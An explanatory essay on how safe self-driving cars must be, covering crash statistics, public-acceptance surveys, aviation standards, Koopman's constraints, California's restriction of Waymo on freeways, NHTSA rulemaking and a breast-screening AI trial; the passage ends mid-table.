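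| Way of travelling | Occupant deaths per 100 million person-miles | Occupant deaths per 100 million person-hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Car | 0.28 | 7.9 |
| Passenger train | 0.034 | 0.8 |
| Bus | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| Commercial aircraft | 0.001 | 0.52 |

Per mile, a car occupant is about 19 times as likely to die as a bus passenger. Someone who switches from the bus to a car that is 10 per cent safer than today's would face about 17 times the risk, and even a car that is 90 per cent safer would be nearly twice as dangerous as the bus.

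Goodall considers buses the best comparison for automated vehicles, because they use the same roads and have trained drivers and regular inspections. But buses protect their passengers much better than they protect anybody else. They kill 1.6 people outside the vehicle per 100 million vehicle-miles, twice the rate for cars, although the rates per hour of driving are similar. A standard based only on the safety of bus passengers would not protect pedestrians.

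### Consent and the comparison with drug trials

Slotkin and a co-author of *Driving Intelligence*, a book on automated vehicles that Schneier also quotes, draw opposite lessons from medicine. The co-author argues that if a new drug had caused as many deaths in a trial as automated vehicles have caused on the road, somebody would have halted the trial, and that the drug's maker could not excuse those deaths by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway.

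Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that patients die in many cancer trials, and that what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it. They are right, and a rule that stopped every trial at the first death would have kept many good treatments from patients.

Slotkin's version of the comparison also has problems. Before a trial can end early for benefit, an independent committee normally has to check a randomised comparison against a threshold set in advance. That threshold is usually much stricter than the ordinary 5 per cent, because a committee that looks repeatedly will eventually see a lucky streak. Waymo's injury record, with about 183 injury crashes against 1,024 expected, would probably pass even a strict threshold. Its two fatal crashes, against about six expected, would not pass even the 5 per cent threshold. A successful trial also supports only the treatment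 that patients received, and Waymo's results don't cover freeways or other companies' cars.

Trials also require consent. A patient agrees to take an experimental drug and usually hopes to benefit from it, whereas a pedestrian has no say in whether a robotaxi drives past. But pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, including inexperienced ones, so if lack of consent ruled out robotaxis, it would rule out all cars. Still, people who cannot refuse a risk have a strong claim that it should not increase for them, and that someone other than the company should check.

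### What people say they would accept

By the best-known estimate, the public wants self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. The estimate comes from a survey of 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin, reported in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). The researchers inferred the multiple from how acceptable respondents found a series of death rates, such as one person in 10,000 a year. Some respondents judged these rates for human driving and others for self-driving cars. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the rates that the same percentage of each group accepted. If half of the first group accepts 10 deaths per million people and half of the second accepts only 2, the second group is in effect demanding a car five times as safe.

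Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea. The average ratio for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries. People therefore seem to demand less extra safety when the harm is less serious.

The Tianjin survey also produced a much higher figure for what the researchers called "broadly acceptable" risk. Half the respondents wanted self-driving cars to be about a hundred times safer than current traffic. But people also wanted human drivers to be implausibly safe. The death rate from human driving that half the respondents would accept was about a ninetieth of the actual rate in China and an eighth of it in South Korea. Most people in both countries still travel by road, so the answers probably express what they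 would like rather than what they will tolerate.

Goodall also found that the Tianjin questionnaire gave American crash and death rates only about a quarter of the official ones, which may have led people to ask for lower risks. This casts more doubt on the hundredfold figure than on the four- to fivefold ratio, because the ratio compares two groups who read the same statistics.

In three further experiments, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked people, mostly students, to imagine a taxi ride. They told some that the driver was a human with an average safety record, and others that the taxi drove itself. The South Korean participants gave these average ratings on scales from 1 to 10.

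| Imagined taxi | Acceptance of the risk | Willingness to ride |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average human driver | 4.57 | 6.12 |
| Self-driving, equally safe | 4.01 | 4.64 |
| Self-driving, five times as safe | 4.61 | 5.58 |

People accepted the risk of the safer machine about as readily as that of the human driver. This is consistent with machines needing to be four to five times as safe but does not establish it, because nobody rated a taxi that was two or three times as safe. People might have accepted that taxi's risk just as readily.

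Many people also compare the machine with themselves. Goodall describes Michael Nees's survey of 504 people, in which 81 per cent rated themselves safer than the median driver. The typical respondent claimed to be safer than 74 per cent of drivers and wanted an automated vehicle to rank about nine percentage points higher. These answers are hard to turn into a standard. A driver at the 40th percentile who believes they are at the 70th and asks for a machine at the 90th may want an excellent driver, or only one somewhat better than themselves.

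Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, studied this tendency in three experiments with 4,566 people, having published their plans in advance. They concluded that it combines with algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a program even when it does better than people, to make consumers unwilling to adopt self-driving cars unless the cars meet extremely high and perhaps unrealistic safety standards. The researchers found both biases hard to overcome and suggested that advocates may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

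Overconfidence is only part of the explanation. Suppose that nine drivers have one crash each over a lifetime and a tenth has 11. The average is two, so nine of the ten are safer than average. A machine that was 10 per cent safer than average would have 1.8 crashes, nearly twice as many as each of those nine. Most drivers can therefore be safer than the mean, although 81 per cent cannot be safer than the median. People who refuse a machine that is slightly safer than average may be judging their own interests correctly, even if the machine would reduce total crashes.

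### One crash and every other car

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis crash by crash. People who read about a collision will ask whether they would have avoided it, and they will give the robotaxi no credit for the collisions it prevented. Koopman calls a positive risk balance "table stakes", meaning a minimum requirement. If a fleet were proven to be ten or a hundred times safer, people might eventually forgive individual crashes, but even that would depend on what the crashes looked like.

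Koopman imagines robotaxis that cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 40, but with each of the remaining deaths so horrific that people would suspect murder if a human had been driving. He thinks the outcome is unlikely to be this bad, and concedes that one could still argue for such cars. Rejecting them would mean 39,960 more deaths a year. The example is more useful for predicting public anger than for arguing that the cars should be kept off the road.

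People also tend to judge other machines by one machine's error. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung found that people generalized a failure from one government AI system to another more than they generalized a mistake from one official to another. This inference is sound within a single fleet, because the cars share their faults. It is much weaker between companies that use different software, though they may share methods and suppliers.

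### Near-perfection and the example of aircraft

Airliners provide the usual model of near-perfection. American and European certification guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing only if it is "extremely improbable", which means about one occurrence per billion flight hours. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million hours and attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems. They then divided that tenth among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures:

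(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. It also excludes many accidents, such as those that pilots cause by misjudging a landing. Goodall's figures give about 1.6 accidents per million hours for American commercial flights, most of which killed nobody. Even in aviation, then, accidents are about 1,600 times as frequent as one per billion hours.

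Engineers can approach the target for a single failure by duplicating equipment. If each of three flight computers fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 comes from a defect that all three share, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times more often than the target allows. Designers can reduce that risk by using different hardware and software in each computer.

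It also helps that controllers keep aircraft apart, trained crews handle many of the surprises, and investigators study serious accidents in detail. The system can still fail badly, as it did in 2018 and 2019, when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor. The crashes killed 346 people.

Driving is much harder to fit into this scheme. When a Waymo drove into floodwater or moved off after a lorry hid a police officer, its software handled the situation wrongly, though no component had broken. Engineers cannot measure the rate of such errors on a test bench, as they can the failure rate of a pump or a valve. A second computer running the same software would probably make the same mistake. However, a car can often stop when something goes wrong, unlike an aircraft in flight.

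A regulator that wanted near-perfection might allow one death per billion hours of driving, or one per 27.8 billion miles at Goodall's average car speed of 27.8 miles an hour. If machines met this standard and did all the driving, American road deaths would fall from 40,000 a year to about 115. But a fleet would have to drive 83 billion miles without a death to show that it met the standard, which would take Waymo about 400 years at its spring 2026 pace. Requiring that proof before allowing machines on the road would keep even an excellent one off it indefinitely. The standard is more reasonable as a long-term aim, and the German commission likewise wanted harm to fall until automated driving prevented it completely.

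### Are stricter demands on machines a bias?

Psychologists often attribute the demand for safer machines to loss of control. People accept more risk from things they control, and a driver can slow down when the road looks dangerous, while a robotaxi passenger mostly cannot. This may explain why some drivers do not want to hand over the wheel, but it cannot explain the taxi experiments, because participants imagined themselves as passengers whether a human or a machine was driving and still accepted less risk from the machine.

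Lower trust accounted for that difference better than fear did, though the experiments cannot prove that distrust caused it. Fear mattered more for whether people would get into the taxi. If distrust is the main obstacle, independent checks on a company's claims might win more acceptance than further reducing crashes would.

Accountability is a more substantial reason. A court can imprison a reckless driver, but responsibility for faulty software may be spread among programmers, managers and suppliers. The German commission would move responsibility from the driver to the manufacturers and operators. It compares the cars with airbags: a death from a faulty airbag is a wrong, but the maker is not liable if it did everything it reasonably could to prevent it. The need for accountability is an argument for clear liability rules whatever the crash rate, because a victim's family needs to know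 who is responsible even if the car is five times as safe as a human driver.

The profit motive is a better reason to distrust a company's account of its own safety than to set a particular crash rate. Many people find it worse for a company to make money by exposing strangers to risk than for a private driver to make a mistake. But taxi and haulage firms also make money this way, and nobody requires their drivers to be five times as safe as everyone else.

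The best reason for holding machines to a higher standard is that their makers can improve them. Suppose a fleet injures 80 per cent fewer people than human drivers would, but its engineers know of a cheap repair that would prevent ten more injuries a year. The good average does not excuse leaving those people at risk. The law also requires short-sighted drivers to wear glasses, however good their records, so expecting the repair is not a prejudice against machines. The German commission therefore requires manufacturers to keep improving systems they have already delivered.

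The duty to improve becomes more demanding as a fleet grows, though it does not determine how many times safer than human drivers the machines must be at launch. At half the human death rate, machines doing 1 per cent of American driving would kill about 200 people a year, and machines doing half of it would kill about 10,000. The larger fleet would also save more lives, but by then its makers would have had years of data and revenue to help them remove the faults behind many of those deaths.

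## Standards that count kinds of failure as well as crashes

A rule that machines must be five times as safe as people limits the number of deaths, but not who dies or what the machine was doing at the time. Some safety engineers and campaigners therefore think a good average is necessary but not sufficient. They would also restrict a system that put a particular group at greater risk, routinely broke traffic law or had a known, unrepaired defect.

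### A thought experiment about school crossings

In his essay on what counts as "safe enough", Koopman imagines that every car in America becomes driverless overnight and that road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But in this scenario, every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, killed by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He thinks the public would, with good reason, pay far more attention to the 10,000 children than to the 30,000 lives saved.

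In an alternative world, driverless cars also kill 10,000 people a year, but the victims are as varied as today's and the cars obey the law. Most people would find Koopman's world worse although the total is the same, so they must also care who bears the risk and whether the cars drive lawfully. The example does not show how much these things matter. Someone can be appalled by the children's deaths and still prefer 10,000 deaths to 40,000, and a guess about headlines does not show that this person is wrong.

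The example also combines several features that could each explain the reaction. The victims are children, they are outside the cars, the cars are breaking the law, and every death has the same cause. If the cars were obeying every rule and the same children had run out between parked vans, much of the anger would probably disappear. The common cause makes the deaths look preventable. A fault that makes cars run red lights outside schools would be easy to identify, so parents would want to know why anyone still allowed the cars there.

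### Koopman's constraints

Koopman lists eight conditions that a practical standard would have to cover. The incidents described so far bear on most of them.

| Constraint | What it requires | A case that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles | Waymo's injury record on city streets |
| Defensive driving | Avoiding crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would | The collision in Santa Monica |
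| No risk transfer | No substantive rise in risk for an identifiable group of road users | Cars driving into road works |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall | Cars driving into floodwater |
| Obeying road rules | Breaking a rule only where a reasonable driver would | Cars passing stopped school buses |
| No negligent driving | No behaviour that could cost a person their licence | A car trying to get round a police roadblock |
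| Industry standards | Following the recognised safety and security standards | None; this concerns how engineers build the car |
| Net transport risk | No added harm from extra traffic or from passengers leaving buses and trains | Robotaxis driving empty between fares |

Koopman uses three human benchmarks. He compares the fleet's total harm with that of human drivers in general, its anticipation with that of a professional, and its lawbreaking with that of a reasonable person.

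Each constraint is a threshold, so a car that fails one is unacceptable however well it does on the others. A regulator could instead combine everything into one score. Suppose it counted each child's death in the thought experiment as *w* ordinary deaths, but counted every death today, including children's, as one. The driverless cars would score 10,000*w* against 40,000 for human drivers. They would pass if *w* were 3 and fail if it were 5, and nobody has a good argument for setting *w* just below 4 rather than just above it.

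A single score also lets good results in one area offset bad results in another. Koopman asks whether a company that prevented one passenger's death could run red lights in exchange, and how many fire engines it could block for a rich passenger in a hurry. He prefers what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means looking for an option that meets every requirement instead of the one with the highest score. For example, people shut in a room need both air and water, and extra air does not help someone dying of thirst. The requirements also limit what critics can demand. Koopman sees no reason to hold back a car that meets them all just because it is imperfect.

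Setting thresholds still involves hard trade-offs. Suppose one fleet would prevent 10,000 deaths a year but raise the risk to pedestrians by 1 per cent, while another would prevent 100 deaths and raise nobody's risk. If 1 per cent counts as a "substantive" increase, only the second fleet is acceptable. Koopman would give the people affected a say in such decisions, but they would still need a way to decide.

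### Risk transfer

A risk transfer lowers total harm but raises the risk to an identifiable group. In another of Koopman's examples, robotaxis never kill their well-off passengers but triple the risk to poorer people on foot. Cars killed 7,522 American pedestrians in 2022, so tripling the risk would mean about 22,600 deaths a year. If nobody else died on the roads, total road deaths would fall by about 17,000, but 15,000 more pedestrians would die. The German ethics commission's comparison with vaccination doesn't apply here, because pedestrians would have no reason to accept a measure that made them less safe.

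A test for risk transfer should compare each group's risk before and after machines replace human drivers, because a group's share of the victims can rise even when its risk falls. If human drivers injure 100 car occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and machines injure 10 of each over the same distance, pedestrians go from a sixth of the injured to half, although their risk has halved.

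On that test, Waymo's own figures show no transfer of risk to pedestrians or cyclists. An opinion article, the Los Angeles Times' *Contributor* (2026), cites a 93 per cent reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians, and the company's longer record also shows far fewer involving cyclists. Both figures cover city streets, so they do not show whether the cars endanger freeway repair workers more than human drivers do. That group is so small that harm to them could go unnoticed in any total.

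### Absence of unreasonable risk

Absence of unreasonable risk means that no identifiable hazard remains at a level society would judge unacceptable, whatever the average risk. American vehicle law already works largely this way. The federal statute defines motor vehicle safety as protection of the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, death and injury, and the recall system handles each defect separately. A steering wheel that comes off is a defect even if drivers of that model have fewer crashes than other drivers.

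Waymo's recalls followed this pattern. The company recalled its cars over failures involving school buses, floodwater, closed lanes and a hidden police officer, while reporting far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers. None of these recalls depended on showing that the fleet was worse overall than human drivers.

Koopman points out that regulators do not recall a car for crashing more than others unless someone can identify the reason. He imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars miss subtle signs of danger and rely too much on quick reactions, but they have no fault that an engineer could repair. The roads would become more dangerous, and regulators would have no grounds for a recall. They would need a test of average performance to reject this fleet, as well as the recall system to reject the fleet in the school-crossing example, which is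 better than people on average but has an obvious defect.

Recalls can also be slow, and they do not automatically take vehicles off the road. Waymo finished its software update six months after the crash involving the hidden officer. California used a faster power in November 2026.

### California's order against freeway driving

On 5 November three driverless Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. California's DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, and the order became public six days later.

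According to DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman, the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). He told KQED that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that had followed similar incidents in May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

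The department therefore acted because a kind of failure had returned after a repair, not because of a crash rate. Its condition for lifting the order also concerns kinds of failure. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

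Potter notes that Waymo's claimed 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes did not prevent California's order. But that figure leaves out freeways, so the DMV had no published freeway average to overrule. Someone who cared only about total harm could also have supported the order, on the grounds that nobody outside the company knew how dangerous the cars were at freeway speeds.

Waymo's second recall over closed freeway lanes, filed on 19 November, covered 11 incidents since the start of October. None caused a collision or an injury, but that was weak evidence of safety. If each incident had carried a 24 per cent chance of injuring somebody, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance that all 11 ended harmlessly. The real risk was probably much lower, but 11 incidents were too few to show it, and a regulator who waited for an injury before acting would have left road workers exposed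 to that risk in the meantime.

The case for the order rests on the unresolved defect. The DMV did not show that Waymo's cars were more dangerous to road workers than human drivers are, and we can't yet tell whether the cars had transferred risk to the workers, because nobody knows how often people drive into closed lanes.

WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Koopman as welcoming "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". The researcher Billy Riggs said the data still showed that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, but that such a car often "can't understand context". Both can be right, because most of the data come from city streets and the failures were on freeways.

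The order was also narrower than California's action against Cruise three years earlier. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits altogether. It cited the cars' performance and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023). Cruise denied withholding video of the crash. In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that let it impose more targeted restrictions, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo's cars could keep serving city streets.

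The April rules address other kinds of failure too. Police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. Emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that ignores such an order risks its permit even if nobody gets hurt.

### NHTSA's planned performance standards

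NHTSA has also started to move towards counting kinds of failure. In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, it described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and fire. NHTSA objects to this behaviour however rarely it happens, so it doesn't need mileage data to support such a letter.

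The agency also plans national tests of what it calls "behavioral competencies", things an automated car must be able to do. The tests should be objective, practicable and repeatable, according to the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget. NHTSA would also choose measures to predict and track the safety results of each competency. Agency head Jonathan Morrison wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

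These standards are a long way from taking effect. The agenda lists the project at the "prerule" stage, with a first request for public comment due in October 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), dated 19 November, covers a proposal on vehicle lighting and a December workshop on automated driving but does not mention that request. Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The industry consortium that will gather supporting data has three years and $5 million, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). NHTSA announced the consortium in July 2026, so its work could continue after the term ends.

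Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June the agency withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for reviewing automated vehicles. The Department of Transportation also wants a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. If federal rules prevented states from restricting a fleet before the national tests existed, there might be no authority able to act as quickly as California did.

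However detailed a published test is, manufacturers who know the construction zones on the test track can make sure their cars handle those layouts, and the cars may still fail on others. The defended KataGo programs could likewise stop the attacks their trainers knew about but lost to new ones. NHTSA could vary the test scenes and repeat the tests after major software releases, since the release that disrupted Waymo's response to school buses came after the cars were in service. The tests would still cover only the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

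### Ten times safer on average and never worse anywhere

Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation founded by people who had lost relatives or whose relatives had suffered serious injuries in crashes, published a standard in June 2026 that addresses both the average and its exceptions. Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* calls it the Gain and Guard Rule. Before full commercial deployment, an automated system must:

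- have death, injury and crash rates at least ten times lower than those of human drivers, averaged over all the domains in which it may drive (Gain);
- have no higher rates than human drivers in any single domain (Guard).

A domain here might be city streets at night or freeways in dry weather. The average weights each domain by the miles driven there, so a company could reach the tenfold target with easy miles alone. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere, while a machine has 0.1 per million over 95 million easy miles and 6 per million over 5 million difficult ones. The machine would have about 40 injury crashes against 400 for people, which meets the Gain requirement. But it would be 50 per cent more dangerous than people in the difficult domain, so the Guard requirement would exclude it.

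The organisation thinks "safer than humans" is far too low a standard. Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), which presents the organisation's case, compares this to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as wearing none. The comparison is only partly fair, because going without a belt is the right baseline for learning whether a belt helps, even though it is a poor guide to how good a belt manufacturers should make.

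Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), whose author discloses having contributed to the framework, supports the rule. It argues that a tenfold improvement is not too much to ask because Waymo has already achieved it. Waymo has done so for serious injuries, where a 95 per cent reduction makes its cars about 20 times as safe as people. But the rule also covers all injuries and crashes. Waymo's cars are about 5.6 times as safe for injury crashes, an 82 per cent reduction, and about 3 times as safe for police-reportable crashes, a 68 per cent reduction. On these figures, Waymo would not qualify for full deployment, even though it is the safest large fleet in America.

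The framework would let systems below the tenfold level operate under supervision in stages, with thresholds at, for example, the twofold and fourfold levels. This would let new companies enter the market and cars improve on public roads. How much the framework would restrict Waymo depends on how large a supervised fleet could become.

### Why deaths are too rare for the Guard requirement

The Guard requirement is harder to apply than the average because each domain has only a fraction of the miles. At the American rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths in a domain with 5 million miles is 0.063, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.063), or about 6 per cent. The table gives the chance of a death in one such domain and of at least one death across 20 of them.

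| True safety of the system | One domain | At least one of 20 domains |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same as human drivers | 6% | 72% |
| Ten times as safe | 0.6% | 12% |

One death in 5 million miles is an observed rate of 20 per 100 million, 16 times the human rate. If a regulator applied the requirement literally to observed deaths, a system ten times as safe as people in every domain would therefore have about a one in eight chance of failing in at least one domain by chance alone.

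Ignoring single deaths creates the opposite problem. A system five times as dangerous as people in one domain would still have a 73 per cent chance of driving its 5 million miles there without killing anybody. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system is safer than people would take 238 million miles without a death, whether for a whole fleet or for a single domain. For 20 domains, that is about 4.8 billion miles, or 23 years at Waymo's spring 2026 pace.

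Larger domains would have more data but would bring back the averaging that the Guard requirement is meant to prevent. If a regulator combined all freeway driving into one domain, results from the few miles near road works would be hidden by the rest. *Ten Times Safer* suggests that states agree in advance on one list of domains and a minimum mileage for judging each. That would stop companies and regulators from redrawing the boundaries after seeing the results, but data on deaths would still be scarce.

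### Counting injuries and violations instead

Changing Lanes proposes judging each domain by events more common than deaths, such as injuries, crashes, insurance claims and unlawful behaviour that harmed nobody. Five million miles of driving in a domain reveals almost nothing about deaths, but it is enough to test whether a fleet causes fewer injuries than human drivers. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 19 over that distance. A fleet with 11 or fewer would have shown with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer, and a fleet with Waymo's overall injury rate would have about 3.

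Very small domains remain a problem because a fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles in one without an injury crash to pass the same test. Comparable human crash rates are often missing too, because official mileage figures do not distinguish wet nights from dry afternoons, or streets with different speed limits. A low injury rate would also be weaker evidence of a low death rate on fast roads, where crashes are more likely to kill.

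Violations can reveal a problem before anybody is hurt. The framework includes a "Lawful AV" system under which persistent unlawful driving would lead to a review, then suspension, then loss of permission to operate. California's freeway order worked similarly but covered only one domain.

Counting violations fairly is difficult, however. A standard of "never worse than people" requires a human violation rate, and such rates can be unreliable. In the dispute over school buses, Waymo's cars looked anywhere from 13 times better than human drivers to about 20 times worse, depending on the exposure figures. Camera coverage and police effort would also affect the count, so cars would seem to commit more violations in closely watched cities.

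The number of cars also matters. A person caught passing 24 stopped school buses in one school year would probably lose their licence. If Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, as Koopman assumed, they drove about as far as 600 ordinary cars. If 24 violations were spread among 600 people, hardly any of them would lose their licence. But one piece of software was responsible for most or all of Waymo's violations. Koopman admits that licence points are hard to apply to a fleet that in effect has a single driver.

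A trigger based on recurrence avoids some of these difficulties. If a company reports that it has repaired a fault and the same dangerous behaviour continues, the regulator can restrict the cars in the conditions where it occurs until the company explains why, without needing a human violation rate. The regulator would still have to check that the incidents had the same cause and happened after the repair reached the cars, which was uncertain for some of the Austin violations.

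Traffic law also corresponds only roughly to danger. The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica was travelling below the posted limit when it hit the child. A car that briefly crosses a line to pass a parked van may break a rule without endangering anyone. Violations are therefore a good reason to investigate, but counting them cannot replace injury rates or the search for particular defects. Injury counts for each domain can also miss defects, because they average over the whole domain. A fleet could be safer than human drivers on city streets overall and still run red lights outside schools.

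Engineers can test for some differences in risk before any cars carry passengers. The Families for Safe Streets framework would require a company to show that its system detects people equally well across skin tones, ages, body types and mobility devices. Engineers can measure this with thousands of staged or recorded scenes, whereas a difference in injuries to wheelchair users might take years to appear in the crash record. Equal detection would remove one likely source of risk transfer, but it would not guarantee equal safety, because the car also has to respond correctly to the people it detects.

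### Could these standards block a system that saves lives?

Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (2026) argues that politicians who delay self-driving cars "have blood on their hands", and that critics rely on isolated incidents. It gives the Santa Monica collision as an example, but wrongly claims that the child was unhurt. The Los Angeles Times article says that many opponents want to protect jobs, and cites a count in which labour unions made up 78 per cent of the organisations opposing automated vehicles. People who want to keep the cars out for other reasons could use a long list of constraints to do so.

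Delaying driverless cars can lead to many injuries. At Waymo's reported rates, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. A rule that left 100 million of those miles to human drivers would therefore allow about 310 more injury crashes. Families for Safe Streets would have to count those injuries as harm caused by the tenfold requirement, even if the requirement also led companies to improve.

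The objection is weaker against rules that target particular failures, because a regulator rarely has to choose between accepting a defect and banning the fleet. In Koopman's thought experiment, the obvious response is to require that the cars stop at red lights and to keep them away from schools until they do. The city would still save nearly all of the 30,000 lives. California did something similar when it closed the freeways to Waymo but left the streets open. Such restrictions are easiest to justify when they are narrow and end once the company shows that its fix works.

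The conflict is real if nobody can repair the fault or keep the cars away from where it occurs. Koopman's framework would then rule out the driverless fleet, even though 30,000 more people would die each year without it. Saving enough lives could probably justify an exception. That supports a demanding, public procedure for exceptions, but not excusing every defect in a fleet with a good average safety record.

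### Do human drivers get the same scrutiny?

American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, and nobody proposes banning human drivers because of it. When the Waymo in Austin passed a stopped bus on a remote worker's wrong advice, five human drivers also passed the bus, but the federal investigation was into the Waymo. Defenders of self-driving cars can reasonably complain that a machine's strange mistake gets more attention than a familiar human mistake that does more harm.

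People do face such constraints, however. Police can stop a drunk driver who has not hit anybody, and a court can take away the licence of a persistent speeder who has never crashed. Koopman also points out that companies advertise their cars as never drunk or distracted, which treats some kinds of human driving as unacceptable in themselves. So the companies cannot object in principle when critics look for unacceptable kinds of machine driving.

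Enforcement against human drivers is much weaker, partly because a fine changes at most one driver's behaviour, while an order to Waymo changes a whole fleet's. That justifies quicker action against a fleet, but not neglect of human drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing and says cities should also invest in public transport. A city that restricts robotaxis to protect children at bus stops has at least as much reason to put cameras on its buses and fine the people who drive past.

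## The same comparison in medicine

Medical researchers can randomly assign patients to one of two ways of reading their images and then wait to see who turns out to be ill, whereas nobody randomly assigns car journeys to human drivers or machines. The best example is a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of more than 100,000 women.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the non-inferiority margin

A medical test can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, so doctors report two rates. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose a program reads the mammograms of 1,000 women, of whom 10 have cancer.

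| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Program flags her | 8 | 50 |
| Program clears her | 2 | 940 |
| Total | 10 | 990 |

The program's sensitivity is 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent, and its specificity is 940 out of 990, or about 95 per cent. Only 8 of the 58 women it flags have cancer, because healthy women far outnumber women with the disease. A program that cleared everybody would be correct for 99 per cent of the women but would find no cancer.

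Most such programs produce a score, and their users choose the score that counts as a warning, so whether a program beats a doctor can depend on that setting. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* describes a program that sorted nearly 2,000 chest X-rays into remarkable and unremarkable. At a setting that caught 99.9 per cent of the remarkable X-rays, it cleared 24.5 per cent of the unremarkable ones. At a setting that caught 98 per cent, it cleared 52.7 per cent.

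A new method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the old one, for example because it saves work. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new method is worse by more than an amount fixed in advance, called the margin. Suppose ordinary reading misses 20 cancers per 10,000 women and the margin is 20 per cent, so the new method may miss up to 24. The new method passes only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for its miss rate divided by that of ordinary reading lies below 1.2.

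| Invented trial | Estimated ratio | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Large | 1.05 | 0.93 to 1.18 | Passes |
| Small | 0.95 | 0.70 to 1.29 | Does not pass |

The method in the large trial passes, although it probably misses slightly more cancers than ordinary reading. The method in the small trial looks better than ordinary reading, but the trial had too few patients to rule out that it is much worse. The margin depends on how much extra harm people would accept in return for the saving, so it can't be derived from statistics.

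### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is called double reading. Many countries are short of radiologists, and the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI program could reduce radiologists' workload. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups.

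Women in the control group had standard double reading. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score. On riskier examinations, they first looked at the image unmarked and could then see the program's marks on suspicious spots. The researchers told them to recall women in the riskiest 1 per cent for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

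The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
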